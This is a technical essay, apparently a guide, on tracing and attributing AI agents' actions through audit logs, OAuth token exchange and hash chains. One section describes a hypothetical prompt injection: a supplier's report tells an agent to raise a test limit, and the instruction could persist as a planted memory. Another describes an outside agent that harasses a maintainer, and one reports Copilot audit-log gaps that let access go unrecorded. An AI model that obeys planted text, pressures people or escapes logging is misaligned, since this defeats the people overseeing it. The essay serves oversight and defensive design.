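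The larger problem is that the trace ID is lost when a service doesn't record it, and stable names wouldn't fix that. The warehouse may accept the header and answer the query without writing the ID to its log. A proxy between the agent and the warehouse may remove the header. Many programs connect to a database through the database's own protocol, which may not have a place for the header. The audit log fields that Slack and GitHub document for agents don't appear to include a trace ID.

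Engineers also tend to keep only a sample of their traces, since a few hundred slow requests are enough to find a performance fault. For an audit trail, the company has to keep every trace, because the reviewer can't know in advance which query will matter.

If a service has no field for the ID, the company can often put it in another field that the service already stores. The links in Copilot's commits and Claude Tag's pull requests work this way, since GitHub stores the text whether or not it recognises the link. Among data warehouses, Snowflake lets a program attach a tag to a query, and BigQuery lets it attach labels to a job. If a warehouse logs the full text of each query, the session ID can go in a comment in the query. Ordinary software should add the comment, because the model might omit it or copy the ID wrongly.

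Complete chains seem uncommon. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 primary sources and required that each of an agent's actions be traceable to a human, stay within what that human delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They concluded that few documented deployments reliably meet all three requirements from end to end, though this doesn't show how many would meet the tracing requirement alone.

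### Joining Microsoft's logs for one email

When one company runs all the services, its logs are more likely to share identifiers, but the reviewer has to know which fields to compare. *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, written by Graeber for the security company Red Canary, describes a case in which an agent acting under a human user's identity emails a finance chief at another company with the subject "Here is your invoice". The case is evidently staged, because the user in the logs is Graeber and Red Canary describes the cases in the series as scenarios. The log entries, dated 8 May 2026, still show which fields Microsoft's systems fill in.

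Graeber starts with the Exchange entry in Microsoft's Purview audit log. It contains the user's address, the agent's ID, the recipient, the subject and the time, 15:27:05. It doesn't include the agent's name, and its network address belongs to Microsoft, so that address doesn't show where the request came from.

The second record is in the activity log for Microsoft Graph, the interface the agent's program used to send the mail. Graeber matches it to the first record by the access token's ID and a `ClientRequestId`. One token can serve many requests, so its ID alone might match several, but the `ClientRequestId` identifies the one that sent this email. The Graph entry shows the call to send mail and the real network address.

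Graeber then uses the token's ID to find the sign-in. It's in the log of non-interactive user sign-ins, where Microsoft records agents' delegated work. The sign-in record shows the agent's name (Agent001), its blueprint and its permissions, which include sending mail.

| Log | Field with the token's ID | Field with the request's ID |
|---|---|---|
| Purview, Exchange entry | `AppAccessContext.UniqueTokenId` | `ClientRequestId` |
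| Microsoft Graph activity | `SignInActivityId` | `ClientRequestId` |
| Non-interactive user sign-ins | `UniqueTokenIdentifier` | None used |

Microsoft uses three names for the same token ID. The Graph log also has a field called `UniqueTokenId`, the same name as in the Exchange entry, but it's empty in Graeber's sample. A reviewer who tried to match the two logs on that field would find nothing.

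Matching the records by time within a one-minute window would also have failed, even though they are for the same token. The Exchange and Graph entries both show that Microsoft issued the token at 15:21:45, but the sign-in log shows the sign-in five minutes later, at 15:26:45.

Even with all three records, Graeber had to infer that the agent was acting for a person, because Microsoft has no field that names this kind of sign-in. The inference relies on two values, `agenticAppInstance` for the agent's type and `notAgentic` for the identity it acted for. Graeber recommends reproducing each kind of agent sign-in and comparing the logs it leaves, which is good advice but hard for a company to follow during an incident.

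A fourth record shows how the agent got its access. Entra's audit log recorded the user's consent to the agent's blueprint at 15:06:23, about twenty minutes before the email. The blueprint's ID links that entry to the sign-in.

None of these records contains a prompt. A reviewer could establish that Agent001 sent the email under Graeber's identity, with permission, but not whether Graeber had asked for it. To find that out, the reviewer would need the agent's transcript and a way to link it to the token or the request.

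### How long the records last

Each of these links is useless once a log it depends on has expired. The retention periods below are defaults or maximums, and they vary widely. Anthropic now lets Enterprise customers who have the setting automatically delete inactive Claude Tag sessions. Anthropic's separate audit log, which owners can export, contains chat IDs but not chat titles or text.

| Record | How long it lasts |
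|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra audit and sign-in logs | 30 days on paid plans and 7 on the free plan, as of 2025 |
| Slack search queries | An export covers the last 90 days |
| GitHub audit log | 180 days |
| Anthropic audit log export | The last 180 days |
| Slack audit log | At most two years, since 30 April 2026 |
| Anthropic's Claude Tag transcripts | No default limit; an owner can set automatic deletion after 30 or more days without activity |

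For an action on 6 October 2026, Entra's 30-day retention period would end on 5 November, and Slack's search export would stop covering the action in early January. GitHub's log and Anthropic's export would stop covering it in early April. If someone first questioned the action in May, Slack's audit log would still cover that day, but that log never contained the agent's query or the text of the request.

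The log with the shortest retention period limits the reconstruction if the reviewer needs it to get from one record to the next. In Dana's case, losing Slack's search history would matter little, but losing the transcript would be much worse because it's the only record that contains both the warehouse query and the conversation behind it. If an owner set Claude Tag to delete sessions after 30 days without activity, the transcript could be the first record deleted. Anthropic doesn't record these deletions in the audit log, so a reviewer who finds no transcript may not be able to tell whether one ever existed.

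In Graeber's case, the sign-in log would probably expire first. The Exchange entry would still contain the agent's ID, but the reviewer would lose the record of the agent's name and permissions at the time. The Graph activity log might never have existed, because as of 2025 Microsoft kept it only if an administrator had set up a place to store it. Without that log, a reviewer could still match the email to the sign-in, since the Exchange entry also contains the token's ID.

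The usual remedy is to copy the logs to a SIEM before they expire. GitHub recommends this for its audit log, and Copilot's session stream can go to the same SIEM. Slack suggests exporting its log for longer storage. The company should check that the copies include the fields that link records. Many SIEMs convert logs to a common format, and whoever sets up the conversion could easily drop a field like `SignInActivityId` that looks unimportant.

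### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) must keep the logs these systems generate, to the extent that the logs are under their control. They must do so for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise.

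These articles apply only to high-risk systems, and an agent that repairs deployment tests is almost certainly not one. The classification depends largely on how a company uses the system. If Dana's employer used the same agent to rank job applicants, the duties would probably apply, because the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet, even to those systems. The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

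Six months is 181 to 184 days, depending on the starting date, so a log kept for 180 days falls just short. This may not matter for GitHub's audit log, because the duty covers logs that the AI system itself generates, and GitHub's log comes from a service the agent uses. The same is presumably true of the warehouse's log. A recruitment agent's deployer could therefore keep the agent's transcripts for six months, as the Act requires, and still be unable to match them to the applicant database's logs if the database deletes those after 30 days.

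## Attributing an action to a person

Even if every log survives and the reviewer can join them, the trail may lead to a program instead of a person. Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for authenticated calls that no record connects to a task a human authorised. These calls pass every formal check because the credential is valid and the service recognises the account. Surapani and colleagues consider them more dangerous than calls without a valid credential because they look legitimate.

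Whether a call falls into the gap depends on all the records the company holds. The warehouse's log lists the agent's 10:10 query under a service account, but the session transcript connects it to the thread that Dana started and Tomas joined. If the company deletes transcripts after 30 days without activity and nobody posts in the thread again, the query will probably fall into the gap in early November.

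The ticket change at 16:40 has a different fault, because the trail does lead to a person, but Dana didn't make the change.

Few companies say they can trace what their agents do. *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by Strata, which sells identity software, reports that 28% of organisations could reliably trace agent actions "to a human or system" across all their environments. Surapani and colleagues describe the same figure as tracing actions to a human sponsor, which is narrower than the survey's wording. The 28% could include companies that can trace every query, but only to a service account, so the share that can trace actions to a person is probably lower. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% can't clearly tell agent activity from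 human activity. Both figures are self-reported.

### A token for the user and the agent

OAuth has had a partial remedy since January 2020. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes two ways for a program to act for a user. With impersonation, the program gets the user's rights, and the service can't distinguish it from the user. With delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the service can identify it as acting for the user.

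The agent's access to the ticket tracker in the running example amounts to impersonation. Token exchange would let the company replace it with delegation:

1. Dana authorises the agent, which receives a token that represents her. The agent also has a token of its own.
2. Before changing the ticket, the agent's program sends both tokens to the company's authorization server, the system that issues tokens. It specifies that it wants to edit tickets in the tracker.
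3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether the agent may act for Dana. Her token can include a field called `may_act` that lists who may.
4. The server issues a new token for the tracker, with Dana as the subject and the agent in a field called `act`, for "actor".
5. The agent presents the new token, and the tracker can log both names.

Decoded, the new token might look like this:

```
{
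  "iss": "shop-login",
  "aud": "ticket-tracker",
  "exp": 1791305100,
  "scope": "tickets.write",
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "checkout-agent" }
}
```

`iss` is the server that issued the token, `aud` is the service that should accept it, and `exp` is the time it expires, here 16:45. `sub` is the subject, the user whose authority the agent is using.

If the agent's program sends only Dana's token in the second step, the server can't express delegation, so the new token will impersonate her. Even if the program sends the agent's token too, the server may leave the agent out of the new token. A company can therefore use token exchange throughout and still have logs that show only Dana.

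Now suppose the agent starts a sub-agent to update the ticket. The sub-agent exchanges the token again, and the server puts one `act` field inside another:

```
{
  "aud": "ticket-tracker",
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "ticket-writer",
    "act": { "sub": "checkout-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. From this token the tracker could write the following log entry:

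```
{
  "time": "2026-10-06T16:40:03Z",
  "action": "ticket.status_changed",
  "ticket": "CHK-212",
  "subject": "dana@example.com",
  "actor": "ticket-writer",
  "prior_actors": ["checkout-agent"]
}
```

A reviewer who reads this entry won't conclude that Dana changed the ticket herself. But the specification covers the token, not the log, so the tracker's maker has to add the fields to the log.

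Jones and colleagues require the service to base access decisions only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as "informational only". The tracker therefore must not refuse the sub-agent just because the agent that started it has no right to edit tickets. The authorization server would have to apply *SARC*'s rule, which limits an action to what everyone in the chain may do, when it decides which permissions to put in the token. Since no access decision depends on the earlier actors' names, a mistake in them may go unnoticed until someone investigates.

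The number of levels can also exceed the number of agents. If one agent exchanges its token twice, for example to narrow its permissions, the server may add the agent's name twice.

The entry shows that Dana authorised the agent at some point before 16:40, but not that she was at work at that time. The exchange doesn't tie the new token's lifetime to the old one's, and the server can issue a refresh token, which lets a program get new tokens when the user is away. If Dana later withdraws her authorisation, tokens the agent has already obtained through the exchange may keep working unless the company's system also cancels them.

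### What the token leaves out

The log entry still doesn't include Tomas, whose message led to the change. Dana is the subject because the agent is using her authorisation, and the token has no standard field for a second person who gave the instruction.

The permission is also much broader than the request. `tickets.write` could let the agent comment on a ticket, change its status or perhaps delete it. Surapani and colleagues describe Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that adds structured details of a particular transaction, so a token could allow comments on one ticket only. Somebody would still have to turn "keep the ticket up to date" into those details. If the agent does this and misreads the request, the token will contain the same mistake.

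Digital signatures have a similar limit. According to Surapani and colleagues, they can reliably prove that the holder of a key signed something, but not that a person intended a particular effect. They describe a protocol, Human Delegation Provenance, that captures a person's authorisation when a session starts and adds a signed record each time one agent delegates to another. A reviewer can check the whole chain without contacting the server that issued it. That would stop an agent's operator from quietly removing a link, but it wouldn't settle whether Tomas meant a comment. Surapani and colleagues conclude that more cryptography can't solve this, and suggest asking a person to approve consequential actions or proving formally that an action falls within the original instruction. The second seems a long way off for instructions like Tomas's.

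### How far companies have adopted it

In October 2025, South called for explicit delegation to replace impersonation. The paper also found a gap partway through many connections. MCP had adopted OAuth for the agent's sign-in to an MCP server, but had no full standard for how that server signs in to the final service, such as GitHub, and developers often wrote their own solutions. An agent could therefore present a token that identifies both Dana and itself, and the MCP server could still call GitHub with a general key that identifies neither.

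Microsoft Entra already does something close to delegation, as seen in the sign-in log from Graeber's invoice case. Claude Tag's ten-minute token still does not identify the requester.

Several people have submitted drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth, proposing ways to fill the gaps. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after about six months unless someone renews it, so these proposals are not standards.

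*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common structure for the `act` field, because existing specifications don't represent actors consistently across different kinds of token. The structure includes a machine-readable category for each actor, which a service could use to distinguish an AI agent from an ordinary program. The first version is dated 30 April 2026 and expires on 1 November.

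*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the nested names, pointing out that token exchange has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating a chain as it grows. The draft, dated 15 June and due to expire on 17 December 2026, defines six profiles, including one that discloses the full chain and one that discloses only the current actor. Disclosing only the current actor lets a company hide its internal agents from suppliers, but a supplier investigating an incident would then depend on that company's records.

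Surapani and colleagues also cite a draft called AIMS, which treats agents as programs with delegated authority and stresses that the user's context must be preserved for audit. AIMS doesn't yet specify how to withdraw an agent's authority when a particular task ends.

South recommends that services within one company leave sign-in and permission decisions to a central authorization server. Cross-application access schemes, such as Okta's, extend this to apps from different vendors by having the employer's identity system confirm the user's identity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's draft on agent identity is still a concept paper.

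Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of mechanisms on whether they can attribute an agent's action to a verified chain of principals. None received the top rating. The second-highest rating went to identities for running programs, signed delegation chains carried inside tokens, and tokens that record an action's history. OAuth was rated only partial. Design arguments and prototypes supported the signed chains, but there was no evidence from several organisations working together. These ratings cover only the literature the team reviewed, so an unpublished system might do better.

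### The same agent in two threads

Even a complete token may identify an agent too broadly. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* separates `client_id`, which identifies a program's registration with OAuth, from `act.sub`, which identifies the actor. If the payments and checkout teams use an agent under one registration, their tokens will have the same `client_id`. Giving each team's agent its own name in `act.sub` distinguishes the teams, but it doesn't distinguish the threads if one team's agent is working in several at the same time.

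Claude may act differently in those threads because, according to Anthropic, a Claude Tag thread keeps the skills, plugins and custom instructions that applied when it started. Suppose an administrator adds an instruction on Monday that Claude must ask the owning team before extending a test's time limit. Dana's thread, which starts on Tuesday, has the instruction, but a thread that started the week before doesn't. Claude uses the same name on GitHub in both threads. If it extends a time limit without asking, a reviewer who has only that name can't tell whether Claude ignored the instruction or never had it.

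Unlike changes to instructions, changes to connectors take effect in Claude Tag on the next request. To reconstruct what an agent could do at 10:10, a reviewer would need to know when the thread started, which determines the agent's instructions, and when the call was made, which determines its connectors.

Surapani and colleagues argue that a useful identity record should include the specific agent instance, its operator, the human or process that authorised it, its available tools and the limits on its authority. They warn that an agent's tools can change without anyone deploying new code. For example, an agent approved to read calendars may later gain access to email under the same name.

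A service could store the session's ID next to the agent's name, as GitHub does for Copilot. The `act` field could also hold the ID, because the specification allows additional information about the actor there. The company also has to keep the instance's record after the session ends, so that people can still look up the ID. Surapani and colleagues recommend marking old agents as retired instead of deleting them.

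### Several people steering one thread

A reviewer can use a session ID to find the right conversation, but several people may have made requests in it. In Claude Tag, anyone in a channel can redirect a running session by replying in its thread, without mentioning Claude again. In Anthropic's example, at 9:02 Jordan asks for a summary of launch preparations, and at 9:06 Sam tells Claude to include the vendors' quotes. The finished summary responds to both requests.

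When Claude Tag has Claude post in another channel for a thread, Claude adds a line with a link back to the thread and the name of whoever last addressed it there. Suppose Tomas asks Claude to announce in the deployments channel when the tests pass, and Dana then asks how long the tests usually take. The announcement would presumably be marked "on behalf of" Dana, even though Tomas asked for it. A reader can open the thread and check, but anyone who relies on the line alone will attribute the request to the wrong person.

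Naming whoever started the thread would give the wrong answer for the pull request, because Dana only asked a question. It is usually best to name whoever requested the action, but a person or a model has to work out which message contained the request. An action can also have more than one requester, as it would if Dana had asked for a fix and Tomas had then set the limit at ten seconds. To record both people, *SARC*'s chain would need to start with a set of people instead of a single principal, p0.

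PROV-DM, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for describing where data came from, is more flexible. It can record that an activity "used" several things and that a program acted on behalf of someone. A log could therefore connect the agent's change to Dana's message, Tomas's message and the warehouse result. Surapani and colleagues say that recording these relations and reconstructing the chain of principals become the same operation, although the graph may be large and slow to search. Deciding what to leave out is harder. A language model can draw on everything in its context, so a cautious record would connect every action to every earlier message in the thread, which would tell the reviewer little about who asked for it.

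### Schedules and triggers

Some actions have no requester at the time they happen, such as those performed by Claude Tag's standing jobs, which are called routines. Owners can see who created each routine. Anthropic's *Set up routines* stated in July 2026 that a routine keeps running if its creator leaves the organisation, but stops if somebody removes the creator from the channel. Anyone in the channel can edit the routine.

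Suppose Dana creates a routine in May that lists stale tickets every Friday. In August, Tomas asks Claude to close the tickets as well. Dana leaves in September, and in October the routine closes a ticket about a real security fault. The settings page shows Dana as the creator, although she never asked Claude to close anything and no longer works there. Tomas's message should still be in the channel, unless someone has deleted it. A better record would include the routine's current owner, the latest edit and who made it.

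Under delegated access, Dana's departure might have stopped the routine, because the company would normally cancel her tokens. Stopping it would have prevented the mistake, but useful jobs would also stop whenever someone leaves. A shared service account keeps the jobs running, but somebody then has to take them over.

An event can also start an agent's work. A Claude Tag routine can respond to a change in a repository, and Anthropic says that a single Claude Code routine can run nightly, start from a deployment script and react to every new pull request. If a contractor opens a pull request that triggers an expensive set of tests, the contractor caused the run but didn't ask for it and may not know that the routine exists. The routine's creator approved such runs in general but didn't know about this one. The log should record both names in separate fields so that a reviewer doesn't mistake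 the contractor for the requester.

Claude Tag may also act without a specific request or event. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes an optional "ambient" mode in which Claude raises information it thinks people need and follows up on threads that have gone quiet. In this mode, the closest equivalent to a requester is the person who turned it on.

### An instruction hidden in a document

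A request may also come from someone the company has never authorised to make one. Suppose a supplier's error report, attached to the checkout ticket, contains a line telling agents to raise the payment test's limit too. The agent reads the report, follows the instruction and opens a second pull request. The agent's token is valid, with Dana as the subject and the agent as the actor. Every field in the log entry is accurate, but neither Dana nor Tomas asked for the change.

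Surapani and colleagues call this borrowed authority. The agent had permission to read the report but not to take instructions from it. To explain such cases, they separate two graphs that people often merge, one showing who passed authority to whom and the other showing where the content came from. Token exchange records only the first. A reviewer needs the second to find the supplier's report, and usually only the session transcript contains it.

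Surapani and colleagues would have the agent's software label each piece of text with its source, and would require new approval for changes an agent wants to make after reading untrusted text. This would help attribution as well as security, because the second pull request would have a named approver. The drawback is that a support agent reads untrusted text all day, and South warns that users could face thousands of authorization requests and start approving them by reflex. The approver's name would then be accurate but not very informative.

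The hidden instruction may not take effect immediately. Claude Tag keeps notes about its work, and any it saves for the whole workspace from a public channel are available in every channel in that workspace. If it saved the supplier's instruction as one of these notes, the instruction could influence another team's session weeks later. Nobody in that thread would have seen the report, and a reviewer reading the transcript would trace the action to the note, not to the supplier. Surapani and colleagues cite evidence that agents can be more vulnerable to planted memories than to direct instructions, because they treat the memories as established context.

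### An outside agent with no known operator

All the cases so far involve agents that somebody at Dana's company set up. Suppose the company also maintains a public software library, and an unfamiliar account opens a pull request. The text suggests that an AI agent wrote it. When a maintainer declines the change, the account argues, opens two more pull requests and starts criticising the maintainer by name. The maintainer wants to find the person who can switch it off.

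The company's own records can't help identify the agent's operator, because its authorization server didn't issue the agent's credential and its identity system has no entry for the agent. GitHub may have an email address and sign-in records for the account, but a maintainer can't see them. The account's profile may name an operator, but the account holder can enter any name there.

Portable digital credentials could let an agent prove who owns it to a company that has never dealt with it. Surapani and colleagues consider them promising but immature. Organisations would have to agree on who may issue these claims, how quickly to report withdrawn ones, and how much of the delegation chain to reveal. They would also need to decide whose evidence counts when several companies' agents cause harm together. An operator who wants to stay anonymous can still choose not to present a credential. The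 maintainer can refuse contributions from agents without a named sponsor, which doesn't identify the operator but limits what the agent can do in that project.

The unknown operator may also be a colleague. Surapani and colleagues use "shadow agent" for an agent that can call tools but isn't registered with its organisation. If an engineer runs one with the team's shared key, the service can identify only the key. Shadow agents are probably common, since only 21% of organisations in the Strata survey kept a real-time registry of their agents.

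### What Claude Tag records about who asked

Anthropic has given conflicting descriptions of whether Claude Tag's administrators can look up who asked for what. The launch announcement promised a log of this, and a help page from the same month described something similar. The technical documentation contradicted the announcement within weeks, but the product page, *Tag Claude in Slack*, still claimed in November that administrators can always look this up.

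| Date | Page | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2026 | Anthropic, launch announcement | Promises administrators a complete log of Claude's actions that also shows "who requested each task" |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, help page | The Audit view "lists every scheduled and one-time task across your organization" |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, documentation | "There is no per-action log of every task and who asked" |
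| November 2026 | Anthropic, product page | "what did Claude do, and who asked for it?" always has an answer |
| 3 December 2026 | Anthropic, documentation | "There is no per-action log of every task and who asked" |

The documentation is the better guide because it lists what each settings page contains. An owner can see scheduled work, memory files and network events, but not a list of one-time tasks. No page or export shows the individual messages people send Claude.

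The product page's claim is defensible if "has an answer" means that someone can work the answer out. That is easy for the pull request but laborious for the warehouse query. A company on the Team plan can't read transcripts, so it would have to search Slack for a thread that matches the query's time and subject.

The product page also claims that the use of every credential is logged. In its June post on agent identity, Anthropic made a similar claim about network calls made with the agent's credentials. Both claims are hard to reconcile with the fact that the export of network events can miss requests.

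Anthropic already has much of the data for the log it announced, since its transcripts can attach a user's ID to each message. It would still need a rule for the "requested by" column when Dana asks a question, Tomas asks for a fix and the agent decides to query the warehouse. If it used the rule for posts in other channels, which names whoever spoke last, the log would look complete but sometimes be wrong.

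### Who should count as the principal

A company could treat the requester, the agent's owner or the employer as the principal responsible for an action. There are arguments for each.

One reason to attribute an action to the person who requested it is that authority ought to start with a person. Surapani and colleagues argue that this person should also be able to contest what an agent did with that authority. The requester also knows what they meant. But sometimes nobody requested the action, and attributing it to a requester can be unfair. Tomas didn't choose the agent's permissions and may not have known that it could change a ticket's status. He also may not have had the right to request the warehouse data.

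If the company keeps its register up to date, every agent has an owner, the employee who set it up or now looks after it. The owner can change the agent's instructions, remove a tool or switch it off, but may know nothing about a particular thread. If one administrator owns the agents in two hundred channels, putting their name on every log entry adds almost no information.

An agent's action could be attributed to the employer, which chose the product, decided where to use it and benefits from its work. Anthropic's argument for separate accounts, that no single person in a shared channel is the right one every time, gives this view some support. A customer who suffers a loss from an agent's mistake will generally want to deal with the company rather than with Tomas. Inside the company, though, attributing the action to the employer doesn't tell a reviewer whom to ask about it.

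These answers conflict only if the log can record just one name. A reviewer needs the requester's name to find out what someone wanted, the owner's name to get the agent corrected, and the employer's name to get an outsider compensated. The subject of an OAuth token is the person whose access the agent used, who may be none of these. In the running example, that person is Dana, who asked for neither the fix nor the ticket change.

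### Assigning responsibility in advance

In the harder cases, better logging won't produce the missing answer, because somebody has to decide it. No record can establish whether Dana or Tomas answers for a routine that she created and he changed. If the company decides after something has gone wrong, everyone involved has a reason to prefer the rule that clears them. An employer could instead adopt rules like these before the agent starts work:

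| Situation | Who answers for the action | What the company has to record |
|---|---|---|
| One person asks for a specific change | The requester for what they asked; the agent's owner for how it did it | The message that contains the request |
| Several people direct one thread | Whoever asked for the change, or the thread's starter if that is unclear | Each message's sender, and any handover |
| A routine runs on a schedule | The routine's current owner | The owner and the latest edit |
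| An event starts a routine | The routine's owner, not the person behind the event | The event and the routine's version |
| The agent follows a hidden instruction | The agent's owner, on the employer's behalf | The text and its source |
| An outside agent proposes a change | Whoever accepts it | The name of the person who merged it |

Deciding early helps even if nothing goes wrong. An employee who knows they will be held responsible for a routine can check its permissions or refuse to take it on. When somebody leaves, their manager knows which routines need a new owner. The company also knows which fields its logs need. If the rule depends on who last edited a routine and no system records that, the company can find out before an incident, instead of ending up afterwards with a result that Nian and colleagues call "undecidable".

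One objection is that the owner becomes a convenient person to blame for what a model did. The rules are fair only if owners can pause the agent and are held responsible just for what they control, such as its tools and instructions. In the case of the hidden instruction, the owner might have to explain why the agent could change code after reading a supplier's report, but not why the model followed that line.

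Strict rules may also lead people to hide their agents. Surapani and colleagues warn of this and recommend quick registration and easy access to narrow credentials for registered agents. If registering an agent takes three weeks and makes an engineer answerable for everything it does, the engineer will be tempted to use a shared key instead.

A company's rules about who is responsible for an agent's actions don't bind anyone outside the company. A court may hold someone else liable, and an anonymous operator on GitHub never accepted the rules. For its own agents, the company can at least make sure that each one always has a current owner available to switch it off.

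## Missing and altered entries

Deciding in advance who answers for an agent's actions helps only if the records of those actions are complete and correct. A record can fail in four ways, and each needs a different check. Here is how each fault could affect the agent's 10:10 warehouse query.

| Fault | How it could affect the query | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Never recorded | The warehouse runs the query but doesn't log it | Another system's record of the same query |
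| Lost on the way | The warehouse logs the query, but the entry never reaches the SIEM | The warehouse's own copy of its log |
| Changed later | Someone edits the query's text in the log | A fingerprint of the log, stored where the editor can't reach it |
| True but misleading | The transcript contains the agent's claim that it checked "all the data", though it read one table | The query and its result |

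### Events that no log recorded

In July 2025, Zack Korman noticed errors in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log while generating entries to test a feature his company, Pistachio, was developing. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes a simple way to reproduce the fault. When Korman asked Copilot to summarise a file, the log normally showed that Copilot had opened it. If he asked for the summary without a link to the file, Copilot still summarised it, but the log didn't show the access. He says this worked on any file.

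Korman calls the log "empty". heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty log entry, and Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an event that lacked the file's name. If the last two accounts are right, the log still showed that someone had used Copilot, and a reviewer who only counted entries would not have noticed the problem. Korman explains that Microsoft records this kind of access as a Copilot interaction, not as an ordinary file access by the user, so no other entry in the audit log would have supplied the missing information.

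Korman reported the fault on 4 July, and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed. On 2 August, Microsoft told him that it would release the full fix on 17 August and that he could publish from the 18th. Microsoft rated the fault "important" but didn't give it a CVE number, the public identifier for a known security flaw. On 14 August it told him it had no plans to notify customers. Korman objected that companies might be relying on incomplete logs for investigations, lawsuits or compliance with health privacy law.

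According to heise online, Michael Bargury, a founder of an AI company, had already described the fault at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024.

Office 365 IT Pros tested the fix by asking Copilot to find and summarise a document without linking to or citing it. This time, the audit record listed the files Copilot had read. That is good evidence that the original trick had stopped working, but it doesn't help a company that needs to know who read a file in June 2025.

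Researchers soon found another gap, this time in Copilot Studio. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Microsoft's log omitted four kinds of administrative change that its documentation said it recorded. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have done the following without leaving an entry for any of the steps:

1. Remove the agent's sign-in requirement, so that anyone could use it.
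2. Turn off the separate service that logged its conversations.
3. Publish the new version.
4. Question the agent anonymously about the company's data.

The last step left no Copilot interaction entry because Microsoft creates those only for signed-in users.

Datadog reported the problem on 2 September 2025 and confirmed by mid-October that all four events were appearing. In November, two were missing again. By January 2026 one was appearing some of the time, and in March Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. Datadog sells log-monitoring software, so it benefits from such findings, but it published its test procedure and a dated account of its exchanges with Microsoft.

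Korman and Datadog both found the gaps by performing an action and then looking for its log entry. A company could test its own agents the same way, by asking the agent in a test channel to perform each kind of action it's allowed to take, then waiting a day for slow logs and checking which entries arrived. The company would need to repeat the test after product updates, since an event can go missing again after its logging has been fixed. Even then, the test might miss a fault like the one Korman found, which depended on how the user worded the request.

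### Entries lost between systems

A service can record an event correctly and still fail to deliver the entry. Claude Tag's export of network events is "best effort", so Anthropic warns that Claude may have made a request even if the export has no entry for it. It tells administrators to also check the connected service's audit log, and the session transcript if they have access to it.

The company can do both for the warehouse query. But if Claude fetched a page from a public website, the company couldn't read that website's log, so the transcript would be the only other place to look. Without transcripts, a company on the Team plan might be unable to tell whether Claude made the request.

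The "at-least-once" delivery of OpenAI's compliance logs is a stronger guarantee. Systems of this kind generally work as follows:

1. The sender stores the event and sends a copy.
2. The receiver saves the copy and sends back an acknowledgement.
3. If no acknowledgement arrives, the sender tries again.

If the acknowledgement gets lost, the receiver ends up with two copies.

At-least-once delivery applies only after the sender has stored the event. If a program crashes before that, or its developers never wrote code to create the event, there is nothing to resend. The guarantee wouldn't have fixed Korman's problem either, because the file name was already missing from the event before it was sent.

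At-least-once delivery doesn't by itself guarantee when an event will arrive. If OpenAI meets its 30-minute target for 99% of events, a workspace that produces 50,000 events a day could still have about 500 that take longer. A reviewer who finds no entry after 40 minutes should therefore check again later.

The company's own systems can lose entries after delivery, for example if a download job skips a file. Numbering the entries helps reveal these losses, because a log that goes from 41 to 43 is missing one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine, numbers its entries and reports gaps in the sequence.

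Reviewers should be careful about what they infer from a log they know is incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm whose policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment before the agent sends it. The authorization server records these approvals, but the firm lost an hour of its log while moving storage. No surviving record shows an approval for one email in that hour. Zhao classes the email as undecidable because somebody may have approved it, and reports the lost log as a separate fault.

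### How a hash chain exposes a change

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to find other data with the same one. A hash chain uses this to connect the entries in a log. The hash for entry *i* is

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i)

where e_i is the entry, H is the hash function and || means joining two pieces of text end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. Each hash therefore depends on its own entry and every earlier one.

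Suppose the log has three entries, and someone later changes the second so that the agent appears to have raised the time limit to seven seconds instead of ten. The hashes below are made up and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent queries `checkout_calls` | 7c1a | 7c1a |
| 2. Agent proposes a limit of 10 seconds, changed to 7 | e05b | 42d9 |
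| 3. Agent moves the ticket | 91f3 | b86e |

If the person edits only the text, a check will fail at entry 2, because the new text hashes to 42d9 and the log still contains e05b. If they also replace e05b with 42d9, the check will fail at entry 3, whose hash was calculated from e05b. But the formula is public, so anyone who can write to the log can recalculate that hash and all the later ones in moments, and every hash will then match.

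The only remaining sign of the edit is that the chain now ends in b86e instead of 91f3. A reviewer can see this only if somebody saved 91f3 where the person who changed the log couldn't overwrite it. Neither the agent nor its administrator should be able to write there, because the agent might have made the mistake that the edit hides, and the administrator may be a party to the dispute.

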